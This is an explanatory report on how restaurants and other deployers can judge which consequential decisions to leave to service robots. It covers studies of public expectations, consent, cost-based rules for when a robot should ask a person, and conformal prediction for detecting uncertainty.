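# Trust and accountability for service robots that make consequential decisions

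## What service robots decide, and what trust and accountability mean

A service robot does useful tasks for people outside industrial automation, such as carrying dishes to a table, taking a parcel along a pavement or cleaning a station floor. The usual reference for the term is *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), known as ISO 8373, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines a service robot as a robot in personal or professional use that "performs useful tasks for humans or equipment". An older wording, still widely used, explicitly excluded industrial automation. The 2021 edition drops the explicit exclusion and instead defines industrial robots and medical robots separately. A draft ISO revision keeps the 2021 wording.

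The standard requires a robot to have a degree of autonomy, meaning that it can carry out its intended tasks based on its current state and what it senses, without a person stepping in. The International Federation of Robotics' *Service Robots* describes a range from partial to full autonomy, and notes that the federation's sales statistics include some machines that a person steers entirely from a distance. The difference matters when something goes wrong, because if a remote worker steers a robot into someone's ankle, a person has made the choice, but if software steers it, somebody has to trace the choice back to the people who wrote, bought or configured the software. Saying that a robot "decides" means only that its software selects one of several possible actions, not that the robot has a mind.

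### How many are at work

Robots that carry food from kitchen to table first appeared in China in the mid-2010s and spread quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when restaurants wanted less contact between staff and guests. Current numbers come mainly from the industry's own International Federation of Robotics. According to its *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than the year before. Transport and logistics accounted for 117,500 of them, or 47%. Hospitality came second, but its unit count was not published. The latest count is for 2024, when suppliers sold more than 42,000 hospitality robots, 11% fewer than the year before, according to the federation's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025).

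These totals don't show how many robots work in restaurants or on pavements. Most hospitality robots in the 2025 figures guide visitors, give information or let a distant person appear on a screen. The International Federation of Robotics' *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom* (2025) explains that the most important class of transport robot in the 2024 data worked indoors, away from the public. The 2025 figures also rest on a sample of 238 suppliers, which the federation does not scale up to the whole industry, and it strongly discourages comparing one year's report with another's. The federation's release has no separate figure for delivery robots, though large American food-ordering companies are already choosing among them, judging by Carscoops' *Grubhub And DoorDash Are Taking The Delivery Robots Uber Didn't Want* (2026). Professional service robots now seem to be an ordinary commercial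 product, but the share of them that moves among diners and pedestrians is uncertain.

### Which decisions are consequential

Most of a service robot's choices matter to nobody. It passes a chair leg with ten centimetres to spare, or twelve. A consequential decision is a choice that can noticeably harm, exclude or disadvantage someone, or that is hard to undo. Four tests help to find these decisions before the robot starts work:

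- How severe is the harm if the choice is wrong? Likelihood is a separate matter, since a rare scald is still a scald.
- Can anyone undo it? A kitchen can cook a second meal, but it cannot take back an allergic reaction.
- Who bears it? A restaurant that loses money through its robot's bad choices is carrying a risk it took for its own gain. A diner with a burnt hand is carrying somebody else's.
- Did that person agree to the risk? Agreement requires knowing about the risk and having a practical way to refuse it, and walking through a restaurant door is weak evidence of either.

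Whether a decision is consequential depends mostly on how severe the harm could be and whether it can be reversed. Who bears the harm, and whether they agreed to it, affects how much care the decision needs and to whom the business owes an explanation. These tests are worth applying to the robot's repeated behavior as well as to single acts. A five-minute wait for soup is trivial, but a rule that serves the same corner table last every night matters more, particularly if that is the only table with room for a wheelchair.

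In this invented example, a restaurant with thirty tables leases a serving robot, a chest-high wheeled cabinet with four trays, cameras, a laser scanner and a touchscreen. Staff load a tray and enter a table number. The robot locates itself by comparing its laser scans with a stored map, then drives to the table. Real serving robots do roughly this much, but the invented one also makes four choices that the restaurant could have left to people.

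| The robot's choice | Severity | Can anyone undo it? | Who bears the harm | Did they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to yield to a child in the aisle | Bruises, or burns from hot food | No | The child | No; a small child cannot |
| Which table to serve first | Slight each time, unfair if it forms a pattern | Mostly, with an apology or a discount | Guests who wait | To some waiting, but not to always being last |
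| Whether to hand a dish to a guest with an allergy | Possibly fatal | No | The guest | To eating there, but not to a missed check |
| Whether to refuse another drink | Humiliation if it wrongly refuses; injury if it wrongly serves | A refusal, yes; a drink already drunk, no | The guest, and people the guest meets on the way home | The guest in part; the others not at all |

Whether to serve a drink is the awkward case, because the two possible errors harm different people. A robot that judges drunkenness from an unsteady walk will eventually refuse a sober guest with a neurological condition. If the restaurant tunes the robot to avoid this, it will serve more people who ought to stop drinking. Adjusting the threshold shifts harm from one group to the other, so a named person should decide how much harm to each is acceptable. Stopping for a child in the aisle also carries risks, because a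 robot that stops suddenly with a full tray can spill it, and one that waits too long can block the way to an exit.

### Fixed, updated and learning robots

After closing time each night, the hypothetical robot's software adjusts its routes and serving order based on the day's experience, for example by avoiding an aisle where it lost time. This is called online learning, which means that the robot's behaviour changes from its own experience while it is in service. Online learning makes the robot harder to answer for than the more familiar fixed robots and robots that receive fleet updates. A fixed robot's software doesn't change, so a test before opening night remains informative, at least while the restaurant stays much the same. A robot that receives fleet updates changes only when its manufacturer sends a new version to every machine of that model. The restaurant may not notice the change,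 but the manufacturer knows what it sent and had a chance to test it.

With online learning, two robots that left the factory identical can behave differently within weeks, and an engineer may never have examined the version now in use. If the robot clips a guest's elbow on Friday, the software that chose its route will be gone by Saturday morning unless somebody has saved a copy. The effects of learning also extend beyond the choices it is meant to change. The invented robot's rules on children, allergies and alcohol change only when the manufacturer sends an update. Yet if it learns that the quickest way to the terrace runs past the play corner, it will meet far more children than it did during testing, under the same rule for yielding to them. A business can check learned changes before the robot uses them in the dining room, and a robot of this kind needs that check.

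### The parties

Five parties are involved when a service robot makes a consequential decision. The manufacturer is the company that designs, builds and updates the robot. The deployer is the business that puts it to work, here the restaurant. Staff load it, work around it and can stop it. The customer uses it or buys the service it helps to provide. A bystander is a person who meets the robot without having chosen to use it. One person can change roles during a meal. A guest who takes a plate from the tray is a customer, but she becomes a bystander when the robot squeezes past her chair on its way to somebody else. The child in the aisle is a bystander even though his parents are paying. Bystanders are in the weakest position because they have no contract with anyone, no say in the robot's settings and often no idea whom to ask.

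Actual business arrangements are more complicated than this list. According to the federation's executive summary for 2025, many service applications use a robotic arm from an industrial robot producer, to which another company adds components and software, so "the manufacturer" may be two or more firms. Under "robot as a service" contracts, a business pays to use a robot it does not own. The worldwide fleet of these robots grew by 31% in 2024, to more than 24,500, and this is already the dominant business model for transport robots in the United States. A restaurant may therefore direct a robot that a second company owns and a third updates. Dignum (2017) argued in *Responsible Autonomy* that even when an AI system directly causes an action, a clear chain must link its decision to the user, owner, manufacturer, developer and anyone else who contributed. Companies in that chain can also close.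 The federation knows of 944 service robot producers, 80% of them small or medium-sized, and many are still raising money or building prototypes. A deployer would do well to ask who will maintain the robot and answer questions about it if its maker closes.

### Trust, trustworthiness and use

Trust is willingness to depend on the robot when something is at stake. A guest with a nut allergy who eats what the robot brings without asking a waiter trusts it in this sense. People can also use a robot without trusting it. A waiter may use it throughout a shift only because the manager insists that every dish goes by robot, and a guest may take a plate from it only because no waiter came, so a count of completed deliveries is poor evidence of trust. Trustworthiness is whether the robot deserves trust, which depends on how well it performs and how well the organisations behind it look after it. A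 friendly face on the touchscreen may raise trust without making the robot more trustworthy.

A deployer should want calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the robot is at the task in hand. Trust above that level is overtrust. Reliability has to be judged task by task, because a robot that steers well between tables may still bring plates to the wrong people, and people who have watched it steer may assume it is good at both.

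Suppose the robot carries 400 dishes a night and delivers 99.5% of them to the right person. Two dishes a night then go to the wrong person, and most guests who get one will simply swap it. But if eight of the 400 are for guests with allergies, and the errors fall evenly, one of those guests gets a wrong dish about every 25 nights. Although not every such mistake will involve the dangerous ingredient, this record is good enough to justify relying on the robot only for ordinary orders. A guest with an allergy who relies on it for allergy orders too has been misled by its good record.

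### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

Accountability is the duty of identifiable people or organisations to explain a decision, submit to judgment on it and put harm right. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, cite a review of 217 articles about non-governmental organisations alone that found 113 different conceptions of accountability. They also find a common core, in which one party owes an account of its conduct and another has a legitimate claim to receive it. Following Schillemans, they divide the process into three phases. If the robot scalds the child, the restaurant tells the parents in the information phase what the robot sensed and did. In the debating phase, the parents ask why it was carrying soup through that aisle at that speed, and the restaurant has to reply. In the judgment phase, the parents, or an authority acting on their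 complaint, reach a conclusion and decide what should follow.

Punishment is one of four remedies that Cranefield and Oren list from work on public services. The others are correcting the error, paying compensation and guaranteeing that the failure will not recur. For the guest with an allergy, replacing the dish is the least important remedy. The guarantee probably matters most to later guests, but the restaurant often cannot give it alone because only the manufacturer can change the software. Accountability also has a drawback. In earlier research cited in the same survey, people who expected to answer for their actions became warier of change and risk. A nervous manager may switch off a useful function just to avoid having to defend it.

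Cranefield and Oren mainly ask whether software agents could themselves give and demand accounts. They suggest that a rational agent would put more effort into goals it expects to answer for, so as to avoid sanctions. That could work, but sanctions matter to an agent only as far as its designers have built them into its goals. A robot can supply information for the first phase, but it has no money to compensate a scalded child. The duty to answer therefore has to rest with people and organisations.

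Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame, which usually requires that they had control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what might follow. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm. Each can exist without the other, and accountability can exist without either. A waiter who sees the soup slopping and says nothing may deserve blame but never have to pay compensation. Where the law does not require fault, a company may have to pay even though everyone in it took proper care. The restaurant manager owes the parents an explanation even if the error was in code she has never seen.

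Dignum divides these terms differently. She groups answerability, blameworthiness and liability under accountability, and uses "responsibility" for being in charge of an outcome or being its cause. On her definitions, a machine that cannot explain its decision may be responsible without being accountable. This usage is coherent, but it makes responsibility mean very little, because a wet floor that causes an injury would also be responsible for it. The harder case is the responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person seems to meet the usual conditions for being responsible. Even then, a contract or law can specify in advance who must explain the harm and who must pay for it.

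### The order of the job

Before putting the robot to work, the restaurant needs to find out what guests, staff and bystanders expect of it, since one person may see a pause in an aisle as polite and another may see it as a breakdown. The restaurant can then choose which of the four decisions to leave to the robot, and may well give the allergy check back to a waiter. The robot will sometimes make its remaining decisions wrongly, or make them correctly in a way that alarms people, so the restaurant needs a plan for limiting and repairing the damage to trust. That plan includes when the robot should explain itself and in what words. An explanation is only as good as the record behind it, so the restaurant next needs to keep records of what the robot does. It can then work on controlling the robot's nightly learning, because without records nobody can tell what changed.

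This report covers blame, the duty to answer and the law on injuries last, although a prudent restaurant settles them by contract before the robot arrives. To write that contract well, the restaurant needs to know what the robot will decide, what it will record and who can change its behaviour.

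## Finding out what people expect of the robot

A restaurant needs to know both what people think its robot will do and what they think it should do. A guest may expect the robot to beep at her until she moves her chair, and still think that it shouldn't. People soon correct a wrong prediction once they see the robot work, but the robot can break a norm, a shared view of how it ought to behave, every night without anyone telling the manager. Because asking people whether they like robots won't uncover these norms, the manager has to ask customers, staff and bystanders separately what the robot ought to do when a child is in the aisle, when several tables are waiting, when a dish is for a guest with an allergy and when someone asks for another drink.

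### Asking for opinions

Surveys are cheap and can reach people who never visit the restaurant. *How Ethical Issues Raised by Human–Robot Interaction can Impact the Intention* (Etemad-Sajadi, Soussan and Schöpfer, 2022) reports a survey of 341 people who watched a one-minute video of Pepper, a humanoid robot, chatting with people at a table on a Swiss business school campus. Respondents then rated statements about service robots from 1 to 7. Job losses worried them most, with an average score of 5.25, followed by privacy at 5.09. Trust in the robot's safety had the strongest link to willingness to use such a robot, with a coefficient of 0.38, where 0 means no link. A wish for robots to act like people came next at 0.325, while concern about jobs had almost no link. A restaurant that judged opinion by how many guests use the robot would therefore miss their concern about job losses.

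The results are weaker as design advice. Etemad-Sajadi and colleagues recommend making a robot's service as human-like as possible, but everyone watched the same robot, so the survey can't show that a more human-like one would attract more users. People who want human-like robots may simply be keener on robots. Respondents' wish for human-like robots averaged 3.9, just under the midpoint. Respondents were also fairly young, 33 on average, and they answered before the COVID-19 pandemic made serving robots a common sight. The survey's responsibility score measures whether people thought the law and its punishments should apply to robots, not whether guests expect a restaurant to answer for a mistake.

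### Rehearsing the scene

Researchers can stage a scene to show people a specific act. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios*, Kaptelinin, Bensch and colleagues (2024) had a Pepper robot serve 24 students at a Swedish university, one at a time. Each student sat beside a researcher who played a fellow customer and was also served by the robot. The researcher was polite to the robot in two scenes and rude in the other two. A hidden colleague controlled the robot, which answered politely or rudely, so that each student saw all four combinations.

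The students rated how justifiable the robot's response was on a five-point scale. Rudeness scored 3.21 when the customer had been rude first and 1.87 when the customer had been polite, while staying polite to a rude customer scored 4.12. The students felt least comfortable when both sides were rude (2.38, compared with 4.21 when both were polite). If a robot that may have to refuse somebody a drink answers abuse with rudeness, onlookers may find it understandable, but it makes them less comfortable.

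The students' answers also depended on how specific the question was. When they described the particular robot that had answered rudeness with rudeness, they most often said that it wasn't nice but they could understand it. When asked about robots being rude to rude people in general, 17 of the 24 disapproved wholly or partly, mainly because a robot has no feelings to hurt. A manager who only collects opinions in a meeting may therefore hear stricter rules than people apply in practice.

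The participants were students on a human-robot interaction course, the food was fake, and nobody was hungry or late. A restaurant can do better by inviting its own staff, some regulars, a family with small children and a wheelchair user on a quiet afternoon, and having the robot act out both possible errors with empty plates. The study had students watch a rude exchange rather than suffer one, which is also worth copying because it shows how a wrongful refusal looks to other guests without humiliating a real one.

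### Watching robots at work

Researchers have to follow a robot to learn what busy people do when it is in their way. Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, followed commercial delivery robots in two districts of Seoul for a week each and interviewed people the robots met. One district was a crowded business centre and the other a calmer area of homes and offices. In both, people consistently gave way and the robots rarely did. A robot honked like a car or played a polite recorded request to pass when a person blocked its path, but it stayed silent for dogs, delivery boxes and other robots. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (Cheon and Shin, 2026) uses the same fieldwork to describe a "robot privilege", under which pedestrians adjust to the robot. This suits people who notice the robot and can move quickly much better than it suits a slow walker or a diner whose chair is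 already against the wall.

People's reactions to the robot varied with the time of day. Cheon and Shin heard office workers heading to lunch complain that the robot was in the way, while workers coming back from lunch sometimes patted it. A restaurant that watches only the Friday rush, or only a slow Tuesday, will miss some of the ways people react.

Video can show expectations that people might not think to mention. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) recorded six hours of video of two cleaning robots in a large European airport, picked out 40 episodes and analysed 22 shorter clips moment by moment. The robots avoided collisions but still caused trouble. One stopped in front of a mother and child, waited until they started to walk round it, then moved into their new path, so the mother had to pull the child clear. In a café queue, a robot headed for the gap between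 two people, stopped there while they moved apart for it, then went round them instead. Another robot was cleaning an empty gate without difficulty until passengers got off a plane. It got stuck in the crowd, and the cleaning supervisor had to drive it away.

These passengers seem to have expected that once a machine stopped for them, it would wait until they had passed. They also treated a queue as something to go round. For the invented robot, yielding to a child therefore takes more than braking. If it stops and then moves off just as he does, his parents won't think it gave way. Brown and colleagues chose their clips to illustrate problems for designers, so the clips don't show how often such things happen. Observers also can't tell just by watching why somebody steps aside, which could be out of courtesy, caution or haste. Cheon and Shin dealt with this by talking to people soon after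 observing them, and a restaurant can do the same.

### When giving way counts as agreeing

Whether a person who makes room for a robot has consented depends partly on how consent is defined. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) reports no experiment, but uses the law on deliberate wrongs to separate several kinds of consent. Actual consent means that the person is willing, whether she says so or shows it. With apparent consent, she isn't willing, but the other party reasonably believes that she is. With presumed consent, the other party knows that she hasn't agreed but reasonably believes that she would if asked. The paper adds reluctant consent, as when a taxi passenger dislikes the route but says nothing. A guest who silently moves her chair forward for the third time to make room for a robot may also be consenting reluctantly.

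The main restaurant example is a robot waiter deciding when to clear a plate. A customer may ask it to, but more often he lays his knife and fork together, pushes the plate away or leans back as the waiter approaches. The robot has to infer his consent from these cues, which can be misleading. He may have put his cutlery in the finished position by accident, and pick up his fork again as the robot reaches for the plate. If the robot misses this and takes the plate, it can ruin the meal, however pleasant its manner. He may also say "not yet", meaning the robot should come back later, or agree and then change his mind.

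The invented robot has no arms, but it faces a similar problem when it serves food. A guest with an allergy who lifts a dish from the tray has agreed to take it, probably believing that somebody has checked it. Sarathy and colleagues point out that valid consent requires the necessary information and the capacity to decide, which children and intoxicated people legally lack. The restaurant therefore can't treat a child's failure to move as permission to pass close by, or a drunk guest's insistence as permission to keep serving. Asking permission for every movement would be tiresome, so it makes sense to match the request to the possible harm. The robot can pass behind a guest once she shifts her chair slightly, but it should ask aloud and get a clear answer before serving her a dish that could kill her.

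### Where people want a robot to act differently from a person

People sometimes expect a robot to make a different decision from the one they expect of a human. In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015), participants read a story in which four miners will die unless somebody diverts a runaway train towards a single worker. They expected a robot to divert the train more than they expected a human to, and were more willing to excuse the human for doing nothing. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and colleagues, 2016) found the difference again, but only when the accompanying picture showed a mechanical-looking robot. People judged a humanoid robot much as they judged a person.

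The story about dying miners gives a reason to doubt that people always see standing still as the safe choice, though it can't supply a rule for a robot that carries soup. People may sympathize with a waiter who freezes when a toddler runs at him, but they may not with a robot that stops and blocks the way to an exit. The restaurant should therefore ask people about the robot's failures to act as well as its actions.

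Fairness also needs its own questions, particularly because the invented robot learns its serving order. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (Claure et al., 2020) studied a program that learns who makes the best use of a resource and shares it out accordingly. Because such a program tends to favour the strongest performer, the study guaranteed each person a minimum share of the turns (at most 1/*n* for *n* people). In the user study, the fairness of the distribution had a significant effect on people's trust in the system.

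A restaurant can apply this idea. Suppose ten tables order at about the same time every evening. If they took equal turns, each would come last on about three nights in a 30-night month. If a corner table comes last on 20 nights, the other tables are getting quicker service because that one waits. A guaranteed minimum would stop the robot from learning that pattern. But equal turns are only one kind of fairness. Guests may care more about who ordered first, and a cook may want the hot dishes to go out before the salads. The restaurant has to find out which rule people accept before it asks the manufacturer to build one in.

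### Staff and others who meet the robot every day

Waiters usually can't avoid a robot at work, whereas guests can choose another restaurant. For *Working with service robots in the dining room*, Mejia, Crandell and colleagues interviewed 42 workers whose employers, an American restaurant chain and a retirement community, required them to use serving robots. Most thought they had been inadequately trained when the robot arrived, and some hadn't been told it was coming. Most, including some who disliked the robot, also agreed that it spared them stress and physical effort. Their complaints were mostly practical. The robot was slow, it sometimes dropped food that the kitchen then had to cook again, and a server still had to walk to the table to unload it. One worker had seen colleagues push or kick it.

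These workers wanted more control over the robot. They suggested slowing it down during busy service and speeding it up at other times, changing its map when they pushed tables together for a large party, and alerting servers by headset when it left the kitchen. Guests would be unlikely to suggest these changes. The workers may have resented the robot more than they said in the interviews. A robot manufacturer put the researchers in touch with the employers, and Mejia and colleagues suspected that several participants felt obliged to say they liked the robot.

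Some shop workers in Seoul had a different problem. Cheon and Shin interviewed people at 15 participating businesses, where staff had to load the robots themselves and follow a separate app that kept beeping if they were slow. One worker, alone at the counter, couldn't keep up with the alerts. A restaurant should therefore ask its staff how much the robot may set their pace, as well as how it should treat guests.

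People judge robots differently once they are familiar with them. Passers-by in Seoul tended to call the robots cute. Couriers, cleaners and others who saw them every day preferred *giteukhada*, a Korean word close to "admirable" that is used to praise a job done well. A security guard said that the robots' friendly eyes couldn't see sideways and that corners were the problem. Opinions gathered in the opening week will mostly be like those of the passers-by, so the restaurant should ask again after a month or two.

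### Whether the robot should be there at all

Restaurants that ask how their robot should behave have usually already decided to have one. In *Stop Pretending Social Robots Are Inevitable*, Thill (2026) argues that research on human-robot interaction does the same. When researchers involve the public, they typically ask how to introduce a robot or which one people would prefer, without asking whether anyone wants it. Thill also doubts that such studies have had much influence on waiter robots, which seem closer to washing machines than to social companions. Diners interact with these robots mainly by taking food off the tray before the robot leaves.

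This criticism applies more to the politeness experiment than to the fieldwork in Seoul, since there is little demand from restaurants for a robot that insults people. Thill accepts that studies of robots already in use, such as waiter and delivery robots, can be worthwhile regardless of what happens in the future. But even a good study of an existing robot can leave out the option of not having the robot.

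Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, made her objection to delivery robots known by protesting rather than by answering a survey. On 14 October 2026, police in Philadelphia arrested her after she stood in front of one. *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (Sottile, 2026) reports that she had made a habit of this since the robots appeared in parts of the city, and that she says she will do it again. Tech Times UK's *Retired Professor, 78, Arrested After Blocking Uber Eats Robot* (2026) reports that she fears for human jobs and regards her protest as protected free speech. A politer voice or a better rule for giving way would not address her concern about jobs.

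Other Americans have been more violent. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn't get smashed first* (2026) describes a crowd pounding a robot in Los Angeles, a man trying to throw one off a bridge in Miami, and three men in Sacramento who filmed themselves slamming one into the pavement and wrote a caption about protecting the world from AI. News stories don't show how common this hostility is, and an attack is harder to interpret than a stated reason.

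Some people value the robots. Some of the American restaurant workers went home less tired, and their customers took selfies with the robot or travelled long distances to be served by it. In Seoul, one restaurant owner told Cheon and Shin that it was uncomfortable to watch human couriers wait for orders under time pressure. The owner of a salad shop liked the free publicity. Even the motorcycle couriers didn't regard the robots as competitors, because the machines were slow and seemed unable to work in the rain. In Los Angeles, a passer-by named Jag Gonzalez, who had already rescued at least one other robot, set a toppled one back on its wheels.

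But most of these benefits go to people who use the robot or profit from it. Some of the Seoul shopkeepers also had commercial ties with the robot company, whose employees ate at their tables. A pedestrian who has no part in the delivery but has to share the pavement with the robot gains little. A restaurant is in an easier position because guests can go elsewhere, and it can give them a real choice by offering a human waiter to anyone who asks. It should also include "no robot" among the possible answers when it asks guests what they want, and ask before it leases the robot, while it can still act on the answers.

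### Expectations for the four choices

For each choice, the manager can write down one concrete scene, including what happens if the robot errs in either direction, and ask each group about it separately. The manager can then rehearse the scene to see whether people still agree when the robot is in front of them, and watch for several full days to catch what nobody mentioned. The groups will sometimes disagree, and the person responsible for the robot's rules should then decide and write down why, because averaging the answers would let a hundred guests who want their food quickly outvote the one family whose child could get burnt.

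The table is a starting point. Its entries on children and serving order draw partly on the studies of movement and fairness. None of those studies covered allergies or alcohol, so the entries on them are guesses for the restaurant to test.

| The robot's choice | Customers may expect | Staff may expect | Bystanders may expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to yield to a child in the aisle | An early, gentle stop that doesn't spill their food | A way to slow the robot down at busy times | That it stays stopped until the child is clear |
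| Which table to serve first | Service in order of arrival, with no table always last | Freedom to change the order, for example for hot dishes | That it doesn't push through queues or keep asking the same people to move |
| Whether to hand a dish to a guest with an allergy | A person who checks the dish and tells them so | Clear notice of which dishes need a waiter | That it doesn't leave the dish within reach of the wrong person |
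| Whether to refuse another drink | Courtesy, privacy and a person who can reconsider | Authority to overrule the robot, and help with an angry guest | That nobody serves a guest who has become dangerous |

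## Choosing which decisions to leave to the robot

Once the restaurant knows what people expect, it can choose from five settings for how much freedom the robot has in each decision.

| Setting | What happens | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts alone | The robot chooses and carries on | Errors are cheap, or there is no time to consult anyone | Nobody may notice a bad pattern |
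| Acts and reports | The robot chooses, then tells a named person | Single errors are small but add up, or staff can still undo them | Worthless if nobody reads the reports |
| Asks first | The robot proposes something and waits for an answer | Errors are costly and a person can check quickly | Delay, and people who approve without looking |
| Hands over | The robot stops and a person does the job | The robot can't do the task | Needs a free person and a safe way to wait |
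| Barred | A person always decides | Nobody can measure the robot's errors, or the guest needs somebody to argue with | People make mistakes too |

How much the robot decides alone can depend on the circumstances. The restaurant might let it pick its own route on a quiet afternoon but require a fixed one when the play corner is full. The robot can choose the serving order and report it afterward, since nobody wants to approve every trip, and staff could use a weekly list of average waits to spot a corner table that always comes last.

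### When asking is worth the trouble

Let *p* be the chance that the robot makes a wrong choice, *C* the average harm from a wrong choice, and *a* the harm from asking somebody, including the delay. If the robot acts alone, the average harm is *p* × *C*. If it asks, and the person always spots the error, the harm is just *a*. So the robot should ask when *p* × *C* is greater than *a*.

The invented robot brings 0.5% of dishes to the wrong person. If a misdelivered allergy dish causes harm worth 50,000 on average, allowing for the many mistakes that hurt nobody and the few that could kill, the expected harm from delivering one unchecked is 250. A waiter's check costs 0.50, so the robot should ask for one. Checking all eight allergy dishes would cost the restaurant 4 a night, against an expected harm of 2,000. These figures are illustrative, and the currency doesn't matter.

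The robot should, however, choose between two aisles without asking. If it has a 10% chance of picking the slower one, and the delay carries a penalty of 0.20, the average penalty for acting alone is 0.02. The penalty for asking is still 0.50. Since this is more than the 0.20 penalty for the delay itself, the robot should choose for itself even if it is certain to pick the slower aisle.

The same rule gives the error rate above which the robot shouldn't work unchecked. It should ask whenever *p* is greater than *a* divided by *C*, which is one in 100,000 for the allergy dish. The robot's error rate of one in 200 is 500 times that limit.

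But people miss errors as well. If a waiter catches only a share *c* of them, asking is worthwhile when *c* × *p* × *C* is greater than *a*. A waiter who catches one wrong allergy dish in a hundred still passes this test, because 2.50 is more than 0.50, even though the check is nearly useless. The restaurant therefore also has to look at the harm that remains after the check, which is 25 per dish if the waiter catches 90% of errors and almost 250 if she catches 1%.

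### Where the sum goes wrong

The probability may be wrong. The 0.5% is an average over all dishes, and the robot could mix up two similar curries on one tray, one of them with cashews, much more often. The robot's own estimate may be even less accurate. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) tested a small language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) as a robot's planner. Before extra training, the model assigned high confidence to a wrong action on every question in their test.

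Large errors of this kind don't change the allergy result, but they can change closer decisions. If an ordinary wrong dish costs 20 to replace, an error rate of 0.5% gives an average cost of 0.10, and the robot should act alone. If the true error rate is 3%, the average cost is 0.60, and the robot should ask. The restaurant should use error rates it has measured, and repeat the calculation with a higher rate to see whether the answer changes.

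A more serious problem is that the person who saves the 0.50 isn't the person who gets hurt. Suppose the restaurant counts only what it expects to pay itself, say 40 for a refunded dinner. The average cost of acting alone falls to 0.20, and under the rule the robot now hands over the allergy dish unchecked, although the guest is in as much danger as before. The calculation has to include the harm to everyone. It would also help if the manager who answers for staff costs didn't set the figure for harm alone. Even counting all the harm doesn't make the decision fair to the guest who gets hurt.

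Some decisions should stay with people whatever the result of the sum. The severity of a possible mistake is, on its own, a weaker reason for this than it seems. If the robot's error rate on allergy dishes fell to one in a million, the average harm from letting it act alone would be 0.05, and if waiters made more mistakes than that, requiring a waiter could lead to more deaths. The case for barring the robot from judging who is drunk is stronger, because the restaurant seldom learns whether a guest it refused was sober, so it has no error rate to put into the sum. The robot may also wrongly refuse people with the same disability again and again. A waiter can misjudge such a guest too, but she can talk to him and change her mind.

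### How a robot can tell that it is unsure

The error rates so far have been averages, but a robot also needs to recognise the particular case in which it is likely to be wrong. One way is conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's unreliable confidence scores into a shortlist that contains the right answer as often as the user demands. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that plan with a language model. Suppose a waiter could tell the restaurant robot to take a dish "to the couple by the window". The simplest version of the method would work like this:

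1. Beforehand, people collect example situations and mark the right option in each. Ren and colleagues used 400.
2. For each example, the software subtracts the model's confidence in the right option from one. A high result means that the model thought the right option unlikely.
3. The restaurant chooses a failure rate it can accept, such as 15%. The software sorts the 400 results from lowest to highest and takes the 341st as the cut-off (401 × 0.85, rounded up).
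4. During service, the model writes four possible next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a confidence score.
5. The software keeps every option whose score is at least one minus the cut-off. If exactly one is left, the robot does it. Otherwise it asks for help.

With a cut-off of 0.7, for example, the software keeps options that score at least 0.3. If table 12 scores 0.48 and table 14 scores 0.41, both stay on the shortlist and the robot asks which one the waiter meant. If table 12 scores 0.90, the robot goes there.

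The shortlist is guaranteed to contain the right option in at least 85% of new cases. This holds however poor the model's scores are, because poor scores produce longer shortlists and more questions. When Ren and colleagues replaced their usual model with an older one in a kitchen task, the robot still met its target, but it needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. For tasks with several steps, they calibrated on whole sequences and scored each sequence by the model's lowest confidence in a correct step.

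Frequent questions can defeat the purpose of having a robot. In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, with a target of completing 75% of the tasks. It completed 74%, compared with 38% when it never asked questions, but it asked at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials.

Later work has reduced the number of questions robots ask. Wang and colleagues trained their language model to produce shorter shortlists, then tested it in a small simulated grid containing keys, balls, boxes and doors. The robot asked more often as they demanded higher success rates, with the steepest increase at the highest targets: 1.0% of steps for 85% success, 4.4% for 90%, 9.7% for 95% and 13.3% for 96%.

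Ren's method assumes that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses, but a robot may understand an instruction and still be unable to follow it. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) addressed this problem in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. Their system predicts the outcomes of several possible movements, and a second AI model compares these with the instruction to produce a shortlist. If the shortlist contains one outcome, the robot acts alone. If it contains several, the robot asks a question, and if it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take the controls. When a robot arm had to put a cup in the correct bin, people intervened for about 6% of its steps, compared with 10% when a person watched throughout and stepped in at will.

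Conformal prediction does not justify delivering allergy dishes unchecked, because its guarantee covers the average case and takes no account of harm. If eight of the night's 400 dishes are for guests with allergies, a robot could get all eight wrong and still meet a 98% target. The restaurant could calibrate on allergy dishes alone, but it would have too few examples. With 400 examples, the lowest failure rate the method can usefully guarantee is one in 401. If the restaurant demands a lower rate, every option stays on the shortlist and the robot always asks. Guaranteeing a rate of one in 100,000 would take 99,999 examples, or more than 34 years of service at eight allergy dishes a night.

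### When the examples go out of date

The guarantee also assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the examples, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Restaurants often break this assumption by changing the menu, opening the terrace or moving the tables.

The guarantee can fail even if the dishes stay the same and only their proportions change. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) describes a test in which it failed after researchers changed only how common each diagnosis was. The same could happen at the restaurant if a school party included several people with nut allergies. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) identifies worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how people operate the robot as other causes.

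The robot's nightly learning may also invalidate the guarantee. According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), this may happen when the rules that control a system are updated, because the new behaviour can change the cases the system meets. Yuan and colleagues therefore recalibrate after their robot learns from a correction. A restaurant would have to recalibrate after any night when the software changed a decision that relies on a shortlist.

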